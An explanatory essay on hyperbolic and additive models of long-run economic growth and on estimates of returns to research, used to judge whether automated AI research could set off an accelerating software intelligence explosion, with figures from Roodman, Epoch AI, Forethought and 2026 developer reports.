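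By 1500 the Old World, which covers 84 million square kilometres, had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, less than half as large, had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, but only about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia's people were hunter-gatherers, with about 0.03 people per square kilometre. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

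If technology had nothing to do with size, the chance of this exact order among the five regions would be 1 in 120. But the regions also differ in their crops, animals and climates, and any of these could have produced the same order. The numbers fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer sets his simple model to match the Old World, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the density he estimates. The model also requires an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his regression for the whole world. He attributes part of the discrepancy to poor data and to treating sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to Eurasia.

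### Why the population loop broke

Kremer's model also suggests why population stopped growing hyperbolically. Population takes time to respond to better technology, and there is a limit to how fast it can grow. If h is one third, population must grow by 3% a year to keep income per person from rising when technology improves by 1% a year. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, so technological progress faster than about 0.7% a year would have made people richer even then.

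Extra income had kept more children alive when incomes were low, but people had fewer children once incomes were higher. Kremer lists several likely reasons, including longer education, better-paid work for women, and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Population growth therefore slowed because technology had grown faster than population and raised incomes, not because food or land ran out.

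This meant that extra output no longer led to extra researchers. In Jones's equation, technology grows more slowly than exponentially once the number of researchers stops rising. That number kept rising for decades because a growing share of people became researchers, but the share cannot exceed 100%. AI systems that do research would restore the link between output and researchers, because a company can use revenue to run more of them without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

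### A random hyperbola for world output

World output kept growing quickly after population growth slowed, so it is a natural place to look for a hyperbola that survived. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Earlier researchers had usually drawn a smooth curve through the data. Roodman instead treats history as one of many paths that chance could have produced. In another, an epidemic might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. In his model,

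growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is gross world product, s sets the pace and δ allows for decay. The growth exponent p is 1 + B. His preferred estimate, from data that start in 10,000 BC, is B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, describes output up to the 1970s as "quadratic-hyperbolic", meaning that it rises as one over the square of the time left before the singularity. That corresponds to p = 1.5, very close to Roodman's estimate.

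In Roodman's preferred version of the model, half of the paths simulated from 2019 output reach a singularity by 2047, and practically all reach one eventually. When the simulations start from output in 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Roodman also compares each value with the model's prediction from the previous value, and these errors follow a pattern. Output was increasingly high relative to the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it has fallen further and further below them since 1960.

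Without random shocks and with p = 1.55, the formula for the time to a singularity requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 for a singularity to occur 28 years later. But gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of only 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the singularity would occur around 2070, and only if growth immediately began to accelerate again.

The date also depends on what Roodman measures. The model gives a median date of 2175 when he fits it to population alone. It fails when he fits it to output per person, because half of its simulated histories explode by 6600 BC. When he starts the output series a million years ago, 98% of simulated histories never take off. He suggests that language, which appeared roughly 50,000 years ago, may have changed the process too much for one equation to cover the periods before and after it.

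Roodman reads the singularity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. He names AI as the most plausible cause of a further acceleration. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output rises steeply and then collapses to zero. He also argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. If output feeds back into people, skills, machines and technology, and land has a weight of one tenth in production, his model explodes unless β is above 10. From American data he calculates a β of about 4 when research effort is measured by spending. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without ending the acceleration, provided that everything else, including population, keeps responding to output.

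### One curve or several steps

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) describes the same history with exponentials instead of a hyperbola. He fits two million years of world output with three periods of exponential growth, called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and each period's growth rate was about a hundred times the previous one's. If the pattern continued from today's doubling time of roughly 19 years, output in the next period would double about every ten weeks. Hanson considers this only a weak suggestion, as one would expect with only two transitions as evidence.

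Steps of this kind can look like a power law. If the growth rate rises a hundredfold each time output rises 300-fold, the best single curve through the steps has p of about 1.8, even though growth within each step is exactly exponential. An endless series of such steps would also have a singularity, as Roodman notes, because each would take about a hundredth as long as the last. The two descriptions differ most in what they imply for the next few decades. On a hyperbola, the growth rate should already be rising, whereas between steps it stays constant until something as important as farming or industry comes along, which the past growth rate doesn't help predict.

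Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the record does not establish continuous hyperbolic growth. Growth may have risen in separate episodes, above all the industrial revolution, and the figures for earlier periods are too unreliable to show steady acceleration between them. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, which re-examines population data up to 2023, gives some support to the idea of different periods. It finds that population grew exponentially at first, with a doubling time of about 2,000 years, and that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700.

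Roodman replies that Garfinkel mainly tests and rejects an exponent of B = 1, the value in Kremer's simple model. But any B above zero gives superexponential growth and a singularity, so rejecting B = 1 does not settle the question in Garfinkel's title. Roodman's mathematics is correct, but his reply does not answer the objection about episodes, because a series of steps also produces a positive B.

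Kremer had already argued that random errors in the data would make it harder to detect that larger populations grow faster. If a population estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Roodman multiplied or divided his oldest figures by as much as 2.7, and changed later ones by less, but the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

Neither test deals with errors that the sources share. Kremer, Roodman and the economic historian Angus Maddison all rely on the same 1978 atlas for much of the period before 1500. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes Maddison's use of it. Hanson's output series builds on Kremer's population figures. These studies therefore agree partly because they use the same guesses. Hanson also used an estimate of half a million people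 for the period before 500,000 BC. Roodman multiplied the area and density behind that estimate and got almost ten million.

Ancient output is even less certain than ancient population. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and for many later dates before 1500 he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. His early output figures are therefore mostly derived from his population figures. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the last few centuries, when growth clearly rose a great deal. The evidence for earlier times can show that growth was extremely slow, but it can hardly show whether growth was rising smoothly or in steps.

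### Constant additions to productivity

Modern data are far better and show a different pattern. Economists measure technology by total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and machinery produces, and usually assume it grows by a constant percentage. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that it instead grows by constant amounts. If productivity starts at 1.00 and rises by 0.01 a year, it reaches 1.50 after fifty years, while exponential growth of 1% a year would take it to 1.64. By then the additive series is growing by 0.67% a year.

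The additive and exponential models are hard to tell apart over one decade but not over several. Philippon finds that the additive model gives useful long-term forecasts, unlike the exponential one. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), he, Callum Jones and a third co-author report that the data favour the additive model even if one starts out thinking it unlikely, and that professional forecasters' predictions also match it.

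When productivity growth is additive, meaning that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, richer economies also build more machines. If a third of income goes to the owners of machines, output per worker eventually becomes proportional to productivity to the power 1.5. Output per worker then rises by a larger amount each year, although its percentage growth rate still falls.

The finding is more pessimistic about research than Jones's equation is. The number of researchers has grown roughly exponentially, which would produce constant additions under Chollet's account or if the distribution of ideas has an exponential tail.

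Philippon's longer record, however, shows that the yearly additions to productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Productivity has therefore grown linearly within each period, but faster from one period to the next. A study covering only the years from 1830 to 1930 would have missed the changes at either end. The two intervals between breaks, of 180 and 100 years, are too few to say whether another break is due.

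### Counts of papers

Scientific publications are a more direct record of research than economic output is. *Growth rates of modern science* (Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz, 2021) combined four databases that reach back to the beginnings of modern science. The number of papers published each year grew by 4.1% a year on average, doubling about every 17 years. A curve with four or five segments fits better than a single exponential, and the changes between segments correspond to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

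The growth in the number of papers is strong evidence that science as an activity has grown enormously. At 4.1% a year, about half of all papers ever written appeared in the last 17 years. But this growth is only weak evidence of feedback. If the number of scientists doubles every 17 years and each keeps writing one paper a year, the number of papers doubles too, even if no paper helps anyone write another. The count may also change because a database starts covering more journals, or because scientists split one result into three papers to improve their chances of promotion.

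The number of papers does not show how much each paper adds. If every doubling of the total number of papers brought the same amount of progress, exponential growth in papers would produce linear progress, much like the growth in Philippon's productivity data. If each paper made all later work a little more productive, the same growth in papers could accompany accelerating progress. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the results of research separately and comparing them with the effort that went into it.

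## Measured returns to research and AI's present effect on AI research

Fully automated research can accelerate on fixed computing power only if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. Nobody can observe fully automated research yet, so economists estimate r from the work of human researchers and assume that AI systems would face the same diminishing returns.

### Calculating r from two growth rates

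When technology grows steadily in Jones's equation, it grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose a field's algorithms become eight times as efficient in three years, which is three doublings, while the number of people publishing in the field rises from 1,000 to 4,000, which is two doublings. The estimate of r is then 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, well above the threshold.

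Suppose the count missed 1,000 company engineers who never publish. If their number also quadrupled, r is still 1.5, because only growth matters. If it rose to 12,000, total effort grew from 2,000 people to 16,000, which is three doublings, and r is only 1. If it stayed at 1,000, the total grew to just 5,000, and r is about 2.3. Chan and colleagues describe this problem in estimates for AI that use the number of authors in a field to represent labour. Such an estimate of r is too high if the people left out multiplied faster than those counted, and too low if they multiplied more slowly.

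Leaving out computing power can cause an even larger error. Suppose labour and chips for experiments contribute equally to research, and the stock of chips grew eightfold. Combined input then rose by 2.5 doublings, the average of two for labour and three for chips, so the return to all inputs is 1.2. But if AI systems take over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, doubling labour raises combined input by only half a doubling, so the relevant return is 0.6. Leaving chips out of the calculation gives 1.5 for the same three years of progress.

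The equal weights in this example also imply an elasticity of substitution of 1, which Whitfill and Wu could neither confirm nor rule out with their data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests taking the weights from research budgets. If a laboratory spends its money well, an input that takes half the budget should account for half the gain from increasing every input by 1%. No laboratory publishes a full breakdown of its research budget.

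The ratio equals r only when output grows at a steady rate, and it understates r if a recent burst of hiring is still speeding up progress. The unit of output must also suit the question, because measuring the square of efficiency counts every doubling twice and so doubles r. The threshold for r is 1 only in a unit where doubling A also doubles the supply of research labour.

### Chips, crops and medicines

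The best-known measurements of diminishing returns to research come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, and find that productivity falls sharply in every area they examine. For chips it falls 7% a year, according to their figure as quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020).

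This shows that β is positive, but not that r is below 1. Chip density has doubled about every two years. If the number of researchers rose by 7% a year to keep up that pace, it doubled about every ten years. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with about five doublings of density, which puts r at about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates based on spending and the price of computation. These are about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both may be too high.

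Progress in farming and medicine has been much slower. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), an earlier brief by Bloom's co-author Van Reenen, reports that research productivity falls by about 5% a year for the seed yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease. For drugs, Bloom and his colleagues also count new molecular entities, the novel compounds that new medicines are based on.

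A 5% decline is smaller than the 7% for chips, but r can still be much lower. If yields rose by 2% a year while the number of researchers rose by 5%, for example, r would be 0.4. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and his colleagues find an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. Epoch AI's own replication gives 0.25.

Returns to research are more than ten times as high in chips as in the economy as a whole, so an estimate for AI research has to come from AI or a closely related field. Even for chips, the measured return is not enough to determine whether automated research would accelerate, because research spending pays for equipment as well as people, and AI would at first multiply only the labour.

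### Chess programs and other software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made the most careful estimates for software in a 2024 paper, which Epoch AI summarises. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers work in public. Each accepted change has an estimate of the rating points it adds. To measure efficiency, the researchers converted these points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same improvement. To measure research input, they counted the tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

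The estimated r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is about 1.1 standard errors higher, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is roughly one chance in eight that the true value exceeds it. However, tests of proposed changes are closer to experiments than to hours of thought, so the estimate may describe what happens when experiments and labour grow together, which is not the case that matters for automated research on fixed chips.

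In four other fields, the researchers had only an average growth rate for efficiency and a count of people who published relevant work. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it as data arrive. One growth rate narrows it only a little. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates:

| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
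| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints | Solving problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error | Use of training data | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold | Solving problems | 3.5 |

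The value for image recognition ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess than to the other four fields because the chess data are much better. The figures for image recognition and reinforcement learning measure savings in training or data, whereas the simple model of automated research depends on savings in running AI systems. Epoch AI concludes that these returns are high enough to allow a singularity from software alone but are not strong evidence for one. Hardware improved as fast as software over the same period and may have made many of the software gains possible.

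### Estimates for AI research

Eth and Davidson think these results leave out two kinds of progress. Better training methods combine with later improvements such as fine-tuning and prompting, which they think could raise r by up to a factor of two. AI systems also gain new abilities that efficiency measures miss, which could plausibly double r again. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in AI software is therefore between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing.

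Neither range is a statistical interval. Even the growth of efficiency, the better measured half of the calculation, is very uncertain. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If research input doubled once a year, that interval alone would allow any r between about 0.9 and 2.4.

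The practical difference between values of r above and below 1 can take a while to appear. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, software doubles in the first month after full automation. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, the same doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Duplication among researchers, which these figures ignore, would make the doubling times change more slowly in both cases.

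Ho and Whitfill reexamined image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to show how fast progress might accelerate. With these values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if AI systems took over all research and nothing else held them back. But a λ of 1.4 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, the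 tenfold rise would take about 32 months. The speed of an explosion is therefore even less certain than the value of r.

Chan and colleagues also list reasons the true r could differ from these estimates. Computing power grew quickly during the years that the data cover, and some inventions pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little, so r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But r could also be higher, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main stage of training. The estimates also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli disputes. Human teams are also a poor guide to how well millions of AI researchers could divide their work, the parameter that Trammell found nobody had measured.

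### A forecast and its judgements

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses estimates of this kind to make a forecast. The forecast starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900, and it assumes that computing power stays fixed. The result depends mainly on how much this initial jump speeds up research, whether progress accelerates afterwards, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

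Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial jump using several rough methods. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated speed-ups of 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole. The geometric mean was 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10 for software because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software. The researchers' answers about separate gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a speed-up of 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

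Their central value for r starts from the estimate for image recognition and goes through five adjustments:

| Step | r after this step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Growth in training efficiency and in the number of researchers |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity 2.5; they use 2 |
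| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar gains | 4 | Judgement |
| No more growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| No larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 | A doubling time of 16 months at fixed performance, instead of 9 |
| Software closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 | An assumed distance of ten orders of magnitude to those limits |

Small changes to the judgements move the result across the threshold. If the factor for capability is 1.7, as in the small experiments, the final r is 1.02. A factor of 2.5, from studies of people, gives an r of 1.5. Leaving out the adjustment for fine-tuning and prompting gives an r of 0.83.

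Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. This figure follows almost directly from their judgement about the range of r, rather than from a frequency observed in data. They let r vary from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2 and treat equal percentage changes as equally likely, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. With a central value of 0.83 and the same spread, the share would be about 42%.

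It also doesn't show how strong the acceleration would be. The central assumptions correspond to a growth exponent of 1.05, so each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last. In the model, r also falls as software approaches its limit. If that limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, as the central assumptions have it, progress speeds up by only about 14% before r drops below 1. So in the central case, nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. Combinations of more favourable values produce stronger explosions.

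Across all the combinations, Forethought gives about a 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of recent AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten years into one. The most speculative input is the distance to the limit, put at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. It is the sum of guesses about how much more efficiently AI could learn than a human brain does, for instance with better data or without the physical constraints on neurons. Davidson and Houlden warn that they have little faith in the exact numbers.

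### Feedback at the present level of automation

Those forecasts start at full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, asks whether feedback is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips. This "self-sustaining acceleration" requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1:

- The returns to research: the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort.
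- The effect of AI on research: the percentage gain in research effort from AI systems that are 1% more capable.
- The effect of efficiency on AI: the percentage gain in capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient.

The product shows how large a 1% gain in efficiency is when it comes back around the loop.

Cunningham and his co-authors put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works like a logarithm, so each added point multiplies capability by a constant factor. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

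With returns of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15% more research productivity per point. Of Anthropic's AI models, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if moving from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual effect appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%, and each cycle of the feedback loop would produce a little over half the improvement that started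 it.

The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, and Cunningham and his co-authors think it is very likely too high. It also covers only labour productivity, and research needs chips as well. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, as one estimate they cite suggests, quadrupling labour productivity would raise total research effort by about 59%, or only 3% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. It depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the paper lists several published values for that rate. The table shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year and nothing else changed.

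| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main stage of training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Main stage of training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Main stage of training, as used in the paper | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages, a more recent estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

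A gain of 9% per point would reach the threshold in the last row, but a gain of 3% would fall short in every row. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that feedback has not reached the threshold, but this depends on discounting the survey and on the choice of growth rate.

The 9% is also an average over a year or more in which AI became much more useful. Suppose productivity rose by 50% over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last six. Each of those six points would then have added about 16%, just over the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the effect to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

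Better measurements would need data that only AI companies have. Outsiders know little about the computing power used to train models since 2024, and they don't know how much the companies spend on running AI systems for research. Headcounts mix researchers with other staff. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If internal coding is a substantial part of the budget, research effort is growing faster than threefold a year. In that case, the estimated returns to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

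### Reasons an acceleration might be temporary

Even if the product of the three elasticities rises above 1, it may not stay there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", which occur when AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1% more efficient saves 0.5% of the total. Once it is ten times as efficient, another 1% gain saves only 0.09%, because nearly all the computing power now goes to the other process.

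Some kinds of improvement also have a low upper limit. If the programs that carry out calculations on a chip reach half of its theoretical speed, AI can at most double their efficiency. Gains are likely to come first in work like this, where AI can check its own results with few resources, and later in the design of new kinds of model, where a test requires many more.

A fixed stock of chips could weaken another part of the loop. In an extreme case that the paper considers, the computing power available for training limits how far better algorithms can raise capability. AI researchers might then invent excellent methods that nobody has enough chips to use. The data that seem to show rapid algorithmic progress would also fit this case, because computing power grew throughout the period.

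Acceleration could also remain narrow. AI systems might become much better at tuning algorithms without becoming much better at judging which research matters or at doing work outside computing. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while broader abilities kept improving at their old pace. Cunningham and his co-authors think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, though they note that a narrow system might discover a method with wide uses, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

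A shortage of good training data could also slow progress. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data, and developers can probably gain from filtering internet text only once. But they can produce more of the tasks and feedback used in later training, perhaps with the help of AI. In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

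### Developers' measurements in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

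These shares of work do not translate directly into speed. If AI does 26% of the work in no time, while people do the remaining 74% as before, research becomes about 35% faster. The result is the same if people do as much work as before and the AI systems' work is added to it. AI may also help with the other 74%, so the total effect could be larger. But some of the additional work may be worth less than what people would have chosen to do, which would make the effect smaller. A rise in AI's share from 1% to 26% in five months is strong evidence that research work is being automated rapidly, but much weaker evidence that research is progressing faster.

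Reported productivity gains from AI vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research, especially when the program writing them can easily produce long solutions.

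Anthropic has also compared how well its models and people choose the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This measure is more relevant to a feedback loop, since good choices save experiments as well as labour. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model, still fails some debugging tasks from real research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

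If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the abilities of new models should eventually improve faster. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its estimate of 15 from data up to December 2025. The rise of AI agents in 2026 has therefore not visibly changed this trend. METR's time horizons, by contrast, have doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. But that speedup began well before AI could do a quarter of a laboratory's research, so feedback is unlikely to be the main cause.

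The index could rise steadily even if AI were speeding up AI research to some extent. If software accounts for half of the 14 points and AI made software research 35% faster, the index would gain about 2.5 extra points a year, or one point in five months. Differences between individual models could easily hide that. The number of researchers and chips has also grown quickly, and without AI's help progress might have slowed. Even if the index clearly accelerated, that would not show how long the acceleration would last, since, as Ord argues, measurements over a limited period cannot establish a singularity.

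### Experiments on labour, chips and better models

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Historical records can't easily separate the effects of labour and computing power, because both grew together, whereas an experiment can change one and hold the other fixed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill co-wrote, describes a direct experiment in which a laboratory would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests replacing some of the people with AI agents. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

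The answers would show how well one input can replace the other. Suppose doubling the number of researchers would make progress 20% faster, and doubling computing power would make it 30% faster. If these effects multiplied independently, doubling both would make progress 56% faster (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). An answer well above 56% would mean that each input is much more useful when the other also grows, so a lack of computing power for experiments would soon limit the value of extra AI labour. If the answer were well below 56%, the two inputs could replace each other fairly easily.

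Another experiment would measure the effect of better AI on research, the least certain of the three elasticities. A laboratory could randomly assign an older or a newer model to its researchers and compare how much they achieve. To reach the threshold of 15% per point, a model that scores five points higher would have to double overall research productivity. An effect that large should be easy to detect, provided that the laboratory measures useful results rather than lines of code or the researchers' own impressions.

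Short experiments of this kind would give much more evidence about duplication and bottlenecks than about depletion. A team uses up few of the easy discoveries in its field in a few weeks, so β would still have to be estimated from longer records. The experiments would also cover a limited range of inputs. Ho and Whitfill imagine a million AI systems that each surpass the best human researchers, and no laboratory can yet test the effect of such a large increase in research labour.
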